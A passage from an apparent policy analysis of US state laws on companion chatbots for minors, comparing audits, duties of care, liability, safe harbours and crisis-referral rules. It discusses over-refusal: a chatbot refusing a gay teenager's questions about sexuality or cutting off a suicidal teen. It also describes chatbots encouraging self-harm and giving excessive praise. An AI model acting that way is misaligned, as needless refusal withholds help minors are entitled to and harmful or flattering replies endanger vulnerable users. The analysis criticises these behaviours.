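| California's AB 1064 (vetoed) | No encouragement of self-harm, or other listed behaviour | No foreseeable capability | None |
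| Connecticut's law as enacted | Measures to prevent similar behaviour | "Industry standards", undefined | None |

Coglianese and Nash write that a regulator can set the level by deciding how much risk is acceptable or by requiring whatever known technology can achieve. The second way is easier for chatbots for now, because a regulator could test the leading products and require the rest to match the best of them. It could also set a much stricter limit for encouraging suicide than for excessive praise. But a limit based on existing products would not force companies to develop better technology, and the regulator would have to revise it regularly as safeguards improved.

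Any tolerance for harmful replies is uncomfortable when a product has many users. If a law permitted one harmful reply in every 10,000 conversations in which a minor mentions suicide, and operators had a million such conversations a year, about 100 minors could receive one without any operator breaking the law. Many legislators would find it hard to vote for that. A ban on harmful replies is easier to defend publicly, but an operator that cannot eliminate them may exclude minors or ignore the rule and risk being sued. Regulators accepted an explicit tolerance for child-resistant medicine bottles, even though a child who opens one can die.

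California and Colorado both eventually chose to regulate operators' preventive measures, California through Adam's Law. Colorado's attorney general has since proposed a way to consider results again under that kind of rule. Draft rules released on 11 August 2026 would judge an operator's measures on factors including how effective the available safeguards are and whether the operator tested its chatbot, monitored it and fixed the problems it found. Tobey and colleagues mention no numerical threshold among these factors, but they expect the final version to influence courts and regulators in other states.

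## The case for safety processes, audits and a duty of care

Some regulation scholars and legislators want a central legal duty to do the kind of testing, monitoring and repair described in Colorado's draft factors. They argue that a legislature knows too little to choose the safeguards, and that officials can't see enough of private chats to enforce a limit on harmful replies, so each operator should have to find and manage the dangers of its own product. Others, mainly consumer and child-safety advocates, want a general duty to avoid harm, enforceable through lawsuits.

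### When officials can neither choose the method nor measure the result

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output. Technique rules apply to the acting stage, outcome rules to the output stage and process rules to the planning stage. Coglianese and Lazer argue that process rules work well when firms differ and officials find results hard to monitor. A single required technique would suit some of those firms badly, and officials can't enforce an outcome rule if they can't monitor results. A process rule leaves the planning to the firm, which knows most about its own risks.

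Companion chatbots fit both conditions fairly well. A maths tutor that remembers its pupils and a virtual boyfriend pose different dangers, even if they look alike on screen, and no official can watch the conversations.

Meat inspection shows how a process rule works in practice. US inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which rarely reveals bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require each meat and poultry plant to manage its own hazards:

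1. The plant lists what could contaminate the food at each stage.
2. It identifies the points at which it can control each hazard, and sets a limit for each point.
3. It checks those points at intervals it has chosen, and keeps records.
4. If a point goes over its limit, the plant finds the cause, corrects it and keeps the affected food off the market.

The department does not approve the plan in advance, but its inspectors can read the records and take their own samples. A plant that ships contaminated food breaks the rules even if its paperwork is perfect.

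A chatbot operator that found its safeguards weakened in long conversations could similarly test every week how often the chatbot misses signs of distress after the hundredth message, and withdraw an update if the rate passed a limit the operator had set. Officials would have more trouble with the sampling, because there is no test for whether a reply has harmed a teenager that is as simple as a laboratory test for salmonella in a chicken.

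In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear tested whether planning requirements change what firms do. She studied laws in 14 US states that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic pollution but did not require them to achieve any reduction. She compared changes over time at about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. The laws reduced reported toxic releases by roughly 30%, but the effect lasted only about six years.

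That is a large effect for a rule that mainly required planning. But the plants already had to report their releases to a public federal inventory, so managers and neighbours could see whether the numbers fell. Chatbot operators publish no comparable count of harmful replies. Planning may have worked partly because the public data exposed bad plans, and we can't tell from the study how much planning would have achieved without that data.

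### How Adam's Law makes operators assess themselves

Legislators built the process rules in Adam's Law on the framework of a halted California ballot measure. OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed the measure, which included risk assessments and audits, in early 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They halted it after a coalition of child-safety and civil society groups objected to its content and to how they had proposed it. The business coalition that opposed the resulting bill, in the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), still welcomed its general approach of combining assessments with default protections and parental controls.

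From July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the chaptered text, gives four "covered harms" that the assessment must address:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
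- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy rights
- unlawful discrimination

The operator must summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm and describe the methods used, including the public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. This requirement is sensible because a company can train a chatbot to do well on a published test without making it safer in other conversations. The operator must also name the kinds of outside help it had, such as any child-safety expert it consulted on new methods. It must then take and document measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it found.

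Meat plants must set their own limits, but the statute does not require the operator to do so. If an assessment found that the chatbot missed 20% of suicidal messages in testing, the law would provide no threshold for deciding whether that was too many. A prosecutor would have to argue that the operator's response was unreasonable.

A "substantial modification" is an update that materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. Operators will be the first to decide whether an update qualifies, and a series of small updates could change a chatbot considerably without any of them requiring an assessment. An earlier version of the bill avoided this problem by requiring an assessment every year. It also required evidence from actual use and attention to differences between age groups. The California Chamber of Commerce asked how an operator could supply evidence from use before launch.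 That is a fair question about a new chatbot, but an operator updating one that teenagers already use could supply such evidence. The enacted law dropped the requirement for evidence from use for both new chatbots and updates.

Each operator must also publish a child safety policy that describes in general terms how its chatbot prevents and responds to covered harms, how it checks ages and how it meets the law's other requirements. An outside auditor must later examine whether the operator has set up and followed policies that comply with the law. The auditor's report must describe the operator's safeguards and document the tests of whether they work. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029 or before the chatbot's public release, whichever is later, and further audits follow every two years. An operator needs an extra audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own assessment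 shows an increased risk to children, which gives it a reason to find no increase.

Most of what operators and auditors write will stay private.

| Document | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The operator, and the auditor where reasonably necessary; no duty to publish |
| Child safety policy | The public |
| Full audit report | The operator; the attorney general on request "for cause", with redactions for trade secrets and privacy |
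| Summary of the main audit findings | The attorney general, within 30 business days |
| High-level summary of the audit | The public, within 90 days |

The full report remains confidential after the attorney general receives it, although the office may use it for enforcement. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in July would have sent every full report to the attorney general and given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data, and it called for an annual public report. GovBuddy's summary of the law still mentions the public report, but the enacted text does not include it. Researchers will therefore have little material for repeating Bennear's study on chatbots.

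The attorney general will depend on summaries that the operators prepare. A company officer must attest that each summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The statute contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors. If AB 1405 is not in force by 1 January 2027, the lead auditor must certify the full report under penalty of perjury, and the operator may not make the auditor's fee depend on the results. If it is in force, the version that applies omits both requirements.

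Operators with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous year need no audit until 2032. This exemption probably covers most apps built only for companionship, including some that pose the greatest risk of emotional dependence. Their operators must still write risk assessments, but no independent auditor has to read them until 2032.

Families cannot enforce these process duties. Adam's Law lets a child sue over harm from a breach of specified rules, such as those on crisis response, default settings and harmful replies, but only public prosecutors can sue over a missing risk assessment or audit. An operator can also avoid nearly all the process duties by excluding minors. Eichen and Leong explain that it would then only have to check ages and publicly describe how it does so. Some operators may find that cheaper than making a chatbot safe for children.

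### Colorado's proposed rules

Under the Colorado attorney general's draft rules, an operator could use evidence of its testing, monitoring and repairs to help show that it acted reasonably. If its chatbot gave a harmful reply, the operator could cite its careful process, but its defence would be weaker if it had never tested for such replies.

The draft would also mandate a specific technique. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that a notice telling minors they are talking to AI would have to stay visible throughout any on-screen conversation. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that the draft creates more operational work than the statutes suggest.

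The rules were still a proposal in late September 2026. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set a 23 September deadline for a revised draft and a comment period running until at least 26 October. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a public hearing to begin on 26 October. The August draft would take effect on 1 January 2027, but the final wording may differ.

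The annual reports that Colorado's act requires may matter more than the factors. The Colorado Attorney General can ask operators for metrics that show "the efficacy and reliability of implemented safeguards". The reporting duty begins on 1 July 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If the office required every operator to run the same test and report the results, Colorado could start building something like the pollution inventory. Reports based on each company's own measures would be much harder to compare.

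### A duty of care and the threat of lawsuits

A process rule can still miss a danger that neither the operator nor the legislature thought of, but a duty of care covers it if a reasonable operator would have foreseen it. Nonnecke (2026), of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* that parents can't be expected to anticipate each new way a chatbot might manipulate or endanger their child. She accepts that lawsuits already help clarify what companies owe their users. But courts usually act after someone has been hurt, so she wants Congress to write an enforceable duty that makes developers take reasonable precautions beforehand.

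Critics say that this would stifle innovation. Nonnecke replies that the car and toy industries have prospered under decades of safety law, and that federal crash ratings made carmakers compete on safety. These examples support safety regulation in general better than a duty of care, because federal law governs cars and toys largely through specific standards and tests, and a crash rating is a measured result.

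Nonnecke also expects courts to demand less of a start-up than of a large company, because the duty requires only what is reasonable. That may be too hopeful. Courts consider the cost of a precaution, but they do not usually excuse a company from taking reasonable precautions because of its size. A 14-year-old who uses a start-up's chatbot needs the same protection as one who uses ChatGPT.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law by staff of the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, goes further. It would require providers to measure the risks of death, suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use, using metrics that the attorney general sets, and to publish information about the results at least quarterly. For minors, providers would have to disable any design feature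 that creates an "unreasonable risk" of those harms. The bill would also require an hourly notice that the chatbot is not human, so it combines safety processes and a duty of care with a mandated technique.

The model bill's liability section is stricter than a duty of care. A provider would be liable for an injury its chatbot caused even if it "exercised all reasonable care" in designing and distributing the product. Suppose a provider trains, filters and tests its chatbot as well as anyone could, and the chatbot still persuades a 15-year-old to starve herself. The provider would probably win under a duty of care, but it would lose under the model bill if her family proved that the chatbot caused the injury.

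The choice between a duty of care and strict liability also affects which products companies offer. Suppose an operator earns $10 million a year from teenage users and has taken every reasonable precaution, but its chatbot still causes $12 million of harm a year. Under a duty of care, the operator does not pay for that harm and keeps serving teenagers. Under strict liability, it pays the $12 million, loses $2 million a year and stops serving them. Whether teenagers are better off depends on how much they gain from the chatbot beyond what the operator earns. If those gains are worth $5 million, the combined benefit to teenagers and the operator is $15 million against $12 million of harm, and strict liability removes a service that was worth having.

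Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* questions whether new liability laws are necessary. The digital rights group points out that the Setzer and Raine families could already sue for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive practices. It worries most about open-source developers, who release models for anyone to adapt and could face claims over uses they did not foresee. The group directs this criticism at the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would make developers prove they had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed.

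Existing law does leave open whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects companies from liability for what their own chatbots write. The section protects online platforms from liability for what other people post, and courts have used it to dismiss many suits against social media companies. Public Knowledge thinks it does not cover chatbot output, but notes that others disagree. A new statute could settle the question without creating a wider duty.

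### When lawsuits work better than rules

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell identifies four considerations for choosing between lawsuits after an accident and safety rules made in advance. For companion chatbots, some of these considerations favor lawsuits and others favor rules.

| Consideration | What it favours | Companion chatbots |
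|---|---|---|
| Companies know more about the risks than officials do | Liability | Operators have the chat logs and test results |
| Companies cannot pay for all the harm they might cause | Regulation | A serious problem with small apps, less so with Google or OpenAI |
| Companies may escape being sued | Regulation | Likely if the harm is gradual loneliness; less likely after a death with a saved chat log |
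| The system is expensive to run | Usually liability, because courts act only after harm | Depends on how common the harm is and how hard each case is to prove |

Liability therefore seems best suited to severe, well-documented harm by a wealthy company. The Raines have several months of chat history and a defendant that could pay a large judgment. A family whose daughter gradually stopped seeing her friends while using a small app has neither, and may never connect her withdrawal to the app.

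California's audit exemption makes this second problem worse. Smaller companies may escape audits until 2032, and they are also more likely to be unable to pay damages. A legislature worried about the cost of audits could instead require small operators to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers their own reason to examine the chatbots. Shavell concluded that regulation and liability often work best together, because each addresses some of the harm that the other misses. Adam's Law allows this combination by preserving claims under other laws.

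### The broad duty California removed

Legislators added an "unreasonable risk" duty to Adam's Law after the bill went before the Assembly committee on 1 July 2026, then apparently struck it out in the last round of amendments, judging by the successive digests on CalMatters. The chaptered text contains no equivalent.

Suppose an operator's assessment omits the danger that its chatbot will encourage a teenager to stop taking prescribed medication. Under the deleted duty, a prosecutor could have argued that the chatbot posed an unreasonable risk regardless of what the assessment contained. Under the enacted law, the prosecutor would have to show that the assessment was inadequate or that the operator broke a more specific rule. Legislators also removed punitive damages, which would have let courts punish an operator as well as compensate the child.

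### Undefined harm and overcautious operators

The California Chamber of Commerce objected most strongly to the bill's definition of psychological harm. It argued that auditors, regulators and courts would have to judge how a hypothetical child of a certain age would react to a chatbot's reply, although children vary greatly in resilience and support at home. The Chamber had fewer objections to the other harms, which are based on established legal categories. Legislators adopted its suggestion to tie privacy and discrimination to existing law but kept the "reasonable child" standard.

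Courts already apply this kind of standard in negligence cases, where they ask how a reasonable child of a given age would have behaved. The word "severe" also excludes ordinary disappointment, such as a seven-year-old's on learning from a chatbot that Santa is not real. The definition now has less legal effect than the Chamber feared, because it determines what operators must assess and mitigate, and a child cannot sue over a breach of those duties.

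The "reasonable child" standard may protect too few children. A reply that would not upset most 15-year-olds could devastate one with depression, and an operator might decide that it need not assess that risk. Foreseeable self-harm would still count as physical harm, which the statute does not limit to a reasonable child, but severe distress without physical injury might not count.

The Chamber's better objection was that staff have a reason to write vague risk assessments if lawyers can use frank ones against the company in court. The enacted law keeps audit reports confidential once the attorney general has them, and no longer requires detailed public disclosure. But it does not expressly bar a family suing the operator from obtaining the operator's own copy. A legislature could give assessments more protection in court, though families would then lose some of their best evidence that a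 company knew about a danger.

ITIF objects to duties of care because it thinks "harm" is subjective. It expects a vague duty to produce expensive and frivolous lawsuits, and expects companies to respond by keeping minors away from useful information about mental health, suicide, eating disorders and sexuality. A supporter of the duty could reply that reasonable care also includes helping minors. A company might breach the duty if its chatbot cut off a conversation with a suicidal teenager, as it might if the chatbot encouraged her to kill herself.

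Lawsuits would penalize companies more for harmful replies than for unnecessary refusals. A family whose child received a harmful reply has a transcript and an identifiable injury, but a gay 16-year-old whose chatbot refuses to discuss his sexuality has little to sue over. Cautious lawyers will therefore tend to recommend refusing. This justifies ITIF's concern about over-restriction, even if the parental controls it prefers would not help a teenager who is afraid to talk to his parents. Adam's Law reduces the problem a little by stating that its content limits do not prohibit age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying.

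ITIF supports some process rules. It praises a Utah law that requires licensed therapists to take part in developing and reviewing mental-health chatbots, and requires testing to ensure that the chatbots pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. The testing requirement is easier to apply than a general duty to avoid harm because it gives operators a comparison, although the risks of human therapy are also difficult to measure.

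### What free-speech law allows

The First Amendment limits what any of these laws can require. Courts generally accept laws that require plain factual notices, but when a law restricts protected speech because of its content, the government must usually show that the restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

Some of the required messages go beyond fact. SB 243 requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which is closer to a judgement, and Oregon's reminder to take a break is advice. An operator would have better grounds for challenging these messages than a notice that the chatbot is not human, though neither message is very controversial.

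Limits on a chatbot's replies raise the question of whether those replies are protected speech. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argue that they generally are not when the AI is operating on its own. They reason that the Constitution protects people, and that a language model generates its reply piece by piece instead of passing on a message a person settled in advance. They rely partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, which suggested that protection may weaken as technology further removes people from an AI system's choices.

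The staff acknowledge two difficulties. A small group that carefully shapes a model's answers to express its own views may be speaking through the model. Restricting a machine's output can also affect the rights of people who want to read it, including children, who have some right to receive information. An operator that writes detailed guidelines for its chatbot's opinions and personality could use both arguments.

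The Florida ruling against Character.AI's free-speech defence does not resolve the question. The judge issued it in May 2025, early in the Setzer case, which later settled, so no appeal court will review it. The ruling also concerned a family's claim for damages, not whether a state may ban whole categories of replies. In July 2026 the committee's staff wrote that courts were only beginning to address the issue.

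The staff also defended the bill by arguing that it mostly covers content that would probably bring legal liability if an adult said it to a child. That argument is persuasive for sexual content and encouragement of suicide, but not for the limit on excessive praise in Adam's Law or New York's ban on expressing personal opinions, because an adult may lawfully tell a child that her poem is brilliant. Those two provisions are more vulnerable if courts decide that chatbot replies are protected speech.

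ITIF predicts First Amendment challenges to time limits as well, because such limits restrict access to speech. Age limits on sexual chatbots are more likely to survive a challenge. Public Knowledge, which opposes most age restrictions, thinks these are probably lawful after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 Supreme Court decision that upheld age checks for pornography sites.

Process rules can violate the First Amendment too. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court kept a block on part of California's earlier law on children's online safety. That law required online businesses to assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful material. The court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made private companies judge and restrict lawful content on the state's behalf.

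Adam's Law also requires companies to assess and mitigate harm, and a chatbot causes emotional harm mainly through what it says. California can answer that operators are assessing their own product, not other people's speech, and that they don't have to publish the assessment. Winters and colleagues, who say they drafted their bill with recent industry lawsuits in mind, similarly aim its "unreasonable risk" provision at design features and settings. But the distinction between design and speech is weaker for chatbots than for most products. An operator can turn off push notifications without changing what the chatbot says, but making the chatbot less flattering requires changing its replies.

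## The case for combining a required minimum with proof of results

A law can require a few techniques, such as a crisis referral, and let an operator replace one if it shows that another method protects minors at least as well. Minors get some protection as soon as the law takes effect, and an operator that develops a better safeguard doesn't have to wait for the legislature to amend the statute. Operators also have a reason to measure what their safeguards achieve.

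ITIF applies this idea to conversations about suicide. It supports crisis referrals, but would put tighter limits on how a general-purpose chatbot discusses suicide than on how one "proven to meet the necessary standards" for helping children with their mental health does. A statute would have to specify who must prove this, to whom and when, and lawyers have several ways to do that.

### Safe harbours and affirmative defences

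Some safe harbours, such as the UK's codes of practice, treat an operator as compliant if it has taken specified steps. Who bears the burden of proof then depends on how the law is drafted. The enforcer must prove that the operator failed to take the steps if that failure is part of the definition of a violation, but the operator usually has to prove that it took them if they are written as an exception.

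Other safe harbours are affirmative defences. Once the enforcer proves that the operator broke a rule, the operator can escape liability by proving certain other facts.

Reason Foundation proposed an affirmative defence for Washington's HB 2225. An operator would have had to show that it took reasonable steps to disclose clearly that the service is AI, and to adopt protocols for stopping the service from claiming to be human and for referring users who mention suicide to a crisis service. The defence would not have covered violations of parts of section 4. The enacted law has no such defence.

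Reason's explanation describes an operator that "maintained and implemented" its crisis protocol, but Reason's draft amendment requires only reasonable steps to adopt one. An operator might therefore have qualified even if its protocol missed half of all suicidal messages.

Utah's HB 452, which took effect in May 2025, comes closer to requiring results. It covers chatbots that hold therapy-like conversations and that users would reasonably expect to help with a mental health condition. But the enrolled text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), makes the risk comparison with a human therapist that ITIF praised part of an affirmative defence. A supplier that skips the comparison does not breach the law by doing so, but it cannot use the defence.

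To use it, the supplier must have filed a written policy with the state and followed that policy at the time of the alleged violation. The policy must describe fifteen procedures, including the comparison with a therapist, which the supplier must make before release and regularly afterwards. The supplier must also keep records of the underlying models, the training data and its safety work.

The supplier has to prove all of this. The bill's operative text contains no "rebuttable presumptions", although its official summary mentions them. Such presumptions would have made a court assume that a supplier had behaved properly until the state proved otherwise.

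Utah's defence is also limited to cases under the state's rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct in licensed occupations, such as practising therapy without a licence. It would not defeat a family's negligence claim or a fine for failing to disclose that the chatbot is AI. The statute does not specify how to run the comparison or how much risk ordinary therapy poses, so a court would have to determine both from expert evidence.

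### Equivalence clauses

An equivalence clause lets a company replace a required technique with one that protects people at least as well. The company must prove this, usually before it makes the change, so it learns whether its method is acceptable before anyone accuses it of a violation. For example, under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the main US workplace safety statute, an employer can obtain a permanent exemption from a safety standard by showing that its own method keeps workers as safe as the standard would. The employer must show this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. Affected workers must receive notice and can take part in a hearing.

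A few provisions of Adam's Law work in a similar way, according to GovBuddy's copy of the chaptered text. An operator can reuse a risk assessment it wrote for another law if the two have "substantially similar scope and effect". The limit on diagnosing or treating children does not apply to a chatbot designed for that purpose if the US Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a medical device. California then relies on a federal agency used to judging clinical evidence.

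The statute has no similar exception for its one-hour session limit, however good an operator's evidence that another safeguard works better.

### Expiry dates and delegation

An expiry date ends a rule on a fixed day unless the legislature renews it, so the rule's supporters have to persuade legislators to keep it. If the law requires a review but sets no expiry date, the rule continues even if legislators ignore the review, and critics have to persuade them to repeal it.

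Putting an expiry date on a basic protection is risky. California is leaving a six-month gap between the end of its three-hour reminder and the start of the replacement, even though legislators planned the change. A legislature that ran out of time could leave a much longer gap.

Delegation leaves technical detail to an agency, which can usually revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute. A US agency generally has to publish a draft, consider comments and explain its decision. A company that challenges the final rule in court has to show that the agency exceeded its powers or acted unreasonably. If the agency instead approves individual products, the company has to persuade the agency first. Germany has long required regulator-approved systems for age assurance, according to Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025).

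### Independent verification organisations

A legislature can also rely on private experts. Fathom, a US non-profit, proposes that states license independent verification organisations to check AI products. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that under Fathom's earlier plan, companies could choose to seek certification in an area such as children's safety and would receive some protection from liability in return. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that this approach keeps up with technology "instead of freezing a single test into law".

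Three states passed laws on the idea in 2026, but none offers that protection from liability. Virginia's law only orders a study (Fathom, 2026; DLA Piper, 2026). The terms of the other two are in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) and the chaptered text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026).

| State | What the law creates | Legal value of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | A study of whether a scheme is feasible | None |
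| Connecticut | A pilot with up to five organisations, from October 2027 to March 2031 | Evidence in private suits over injury or property damage, but not in state enforcement |
| California | Criteria for designating organisations, due by January 2028; companies need not take part | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm |

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, says in a press release from Fathom that under this approach the government sets the safety outcomes and licensed experts verify them. Connecticut's act gives the experts a larger role. Each organisation that applies must propose its own definition of acceptable risk, the metrics for measuring it and the target levels. The state's Department of Consumer Protection then decides whether to approve the organisation. An organisation could propose easy targets to attract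 customers. To discourage this, the department's commissioner can withdraw approval if a model the organisation verified causes the kind of harm it claimed to prevent and the failure reveals a serious flaw in its methods.

Only the attorney general enforces Connecticut's companion chatbot rules for minors, so an operator could not use verification to show that its safeguards met the "industry standards" in those rules. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it begins, which leaves little time to find out whether verified products harm fewer people.

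The June text of California's SB 813 would have created a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard that required "demonstrable outcomes", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The enacted law contains neither standard. It prohibits basing a verifier's fee on its findings, but the company can still choose its verifier and may prefer a lenient one.

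Neither Connecticut nor California lets an operator replace a required safeguard with a different one that a verifier has approved. A legislature that wanted to allow this would need an equivalence clause.

### A model provision for crisis response

The draft below combines the devices. In it, "the department" means the state health department, which is more likely than an attorney general's office to employ people who can judge clinical evidence.

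> 1. When a minor expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, the operator must promptly tell the minor how to reach a crisis service, in the same medium as the conversation. The operator must also offer to connect the minor directly if the device or a linked phone can do so.
> 2. The operator may replace this referral with another method if it proves to the department, on a preponderance of the evidence, that the method is at least as effective at putting minors in touch with a person who can help and does not increase harmful replies.
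> 3. The evidence must include an independent evaluator's comparison of the method with the referral. Before the comparison begins, the department must publish the measure and the largest shortfall it will accept.
> 4. The department may authorise a limited trial to produce this evidence if a research ethics board has approved it and every participant can still reach a crisis service on request.
> 5. Approval ends after two years, or when the operator substantially modifies the chatbot, unless the operator proves that the method still meets the standard.
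> 6. By 1 January 2030, the department must publish an evaluation of the referral and of every approved replacement. Paragraphs 2 to 5, and all approvals under them, expire on 1 January 2031 unless the legislature renews them.
> 7. In a lawsuit, compliance with this section is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence.

Without the trial clause, an operator would have to break the law to collect the evidence it needs to comply in a different way. Only the replacement route expires, so if the legislature forgets to act, operators must go back to the referral and minors still have a safeguard. Companies with approved methods would have good reason to remind legislators of the deadline. However, minors could lose a better method if the legislature is late.

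### A companion with no screen

SB 243 would probably cover a screenless pendant that talks with its wearer, because the law's exclusion for stand-alone voice assistants does not apply to those that sustain a relationship.

Oregon's referral must include a hyperlink, which the pendant cannot display. Under the model provision, the pendant would say the helpline's name and number aloud and offer to place the call through the wearer's phone. Adam's Law already allows a similar connection when a child is in imminent danger.

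Unlike a written referral, a spoken one can be overheard. If a 15-year-old tells the pendant that she wants to die because of what her stepfather does to her, he may hear the reply from the next room. The company might prefer the pendant to ask whether she can talk privately, or to send the number silently to her phone. Either method could be safer, but both depart from the default, so the company would need the department's approval. With no results to show at launch, it would have to start with the spoken referral and test an alternative in an authorised trial. This is a drawback of the approach, because girls in her position could be overheard in the meantime.

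The department could reduce this problem by granting temporary approval based on evidence from simulated conversations. Legislators could also write an exception for users who may be in danger at home, like the one in Adam's Law for parental alerts. But they would have to anticipate each exception, which is one of the difficulties the replacement route is meant to avoid.

The draft also lets the manufacturer avoid offering a connection by building a pendant that cannot link to a phone. A legislature could ban such devices for minors, but it would then be mandating hardware.

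### Weak safe harbours, missing measures and higher costs

A safe harbour can protect poor practice if its conditions are as easy to meet as those in Reason's draft. The model provision treats compliance only as evidence, which lets a court consider how often a crisis protocol failed but also makes the benefit less valuable to companies. Connecticut's pilot will show how many companies volunteer for verification that gives them only evidence in some lawsuits.

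An equivalence clause requires a way to compare two safeguards, and a suitable measure may not exist. Even with one, the comparison could need more users than a small operator has. Suppose 10% of minors who receive the standard referral contact a crisis service, and the department will accept a method whose rate is no more than two percentage points lower. If the true rate *p* is the same for both methods and the permitted shortfall is *d*, the number of minors needed in each group is roughly:

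*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The two constants give the trial an 80% chance of success at the 5% significance level. With *p* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.02, *n* is about 2,800 minors per group, or 5,600 in total. The trial would take about eleven years on an app with 500 suicidal minors a year. It could finish far sooner on a large assistant, so the replacement route would mainly benefit the biggest companies. The department could let small operators copy a method it had approved for a large one, though the method might work less well in a different chatbot.

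Two tracks also cost more to run than one. The state would have to check that most operators provide the referral and also hire people who can assess trials. Qualified evaluators may be scarce. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the committee's analysis of SB 813. Connecticut's department must run its pilot "within available appropriations", so the act guarantees it no extra money.

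The extra cost is hard to justify for an on-screen AI notice, because the notice is so cheap that few operators would pay for a trial to avoid it. It is easier to justify for crisis referrals, where a better method could save lives, and for limits on time or memory, which burden teenagers more than a notice does.

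## Whether the mandated techniques protect minors

The model provision requires any replacement for the standard crisis referral to work at least as well as the referral, which makes sense only if the referral helps. Legislators have also assumed that reminders, time limits and age checks help. Researchers have tested parts of each safeguard, but rarely on minors using companion chatbots. Most of the evidence comes from adults, other products or conversations the researchers wrote themselves.

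### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Legislators require these notices on the theory that a teenager will become less attached to a chatbot if she remembers that it has no feelings. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, dispute that theory in an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on 18 February 2026. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to software and form strong attachments anyway, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

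The two researchers also think reminders could do harm. People may confide in a chatbot because they believe it will not judge or tease them, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment. A reminder that the chatbot is not human could therefore encourage the dependence that legislators want to prevent. It could also upset a lonely user by pointing out that her only source of support is not a person.

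This is an opinion paper, and its warnings about reminders are inferred from studies of other topics. Campos-Castillo's interview with Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, helps separate those inferences from the studies' findings.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| People attached to chatbots know that they are not human | Several studies |
| Sharing intimate details can strengthen attachment | Decades of research |
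| Some users are sad that their companion is artificial | Recent research |
| Reminders may lead users to confide more and become more attached | Inference |
| Reminders may distress isolated users | Inference |
| Reminders may prompt a suicidal user to try to "join" the chatbot | Inference, partly from one young person's final message |

The last claim is the most alarming and has the least support. Besides the final message, Campos-Castillo cites press coverage of two teenagers who died, both of whom had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks. The phrase comes from an online community whose members try to move to alternate realities. She acknowledges that it is unclear whether this interest led to risky chatbot use or whether distress led to both the interest and the chatbot use. The cases also don't show whether a reminder would have helped.

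The argument about distress is better supported. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, said "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI" and explained that it felt as if there was no one else. But that participant was already thinking about the chatbot being an AI. An hourly notice might have made the sadness worse or made no difference.

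### Experiments on labels and tone

Telling people that they are talking to an AI can change how close they feel to it. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 people. Participants had online conversations designed to build closeness quickly, with replies from either a human or a language model. In the more emotional conversations, participants felt closer to the AI than to the human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human.

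A much smaller experiment casts some doubt on the idea that people confide in chatbots because chatbots are not human. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports that 22 adults each talked to two chatbots and revealed more to the one researchers had introduced as a person.

Both experiments compare people who believed they had a human partner with people who knew they did not. Most users of a companion app already know it is a chatbot. The experiments therefore support disclosing this at the start, which hardly anyone opposes, but provide little evidence about repeating the disclosure every hour.

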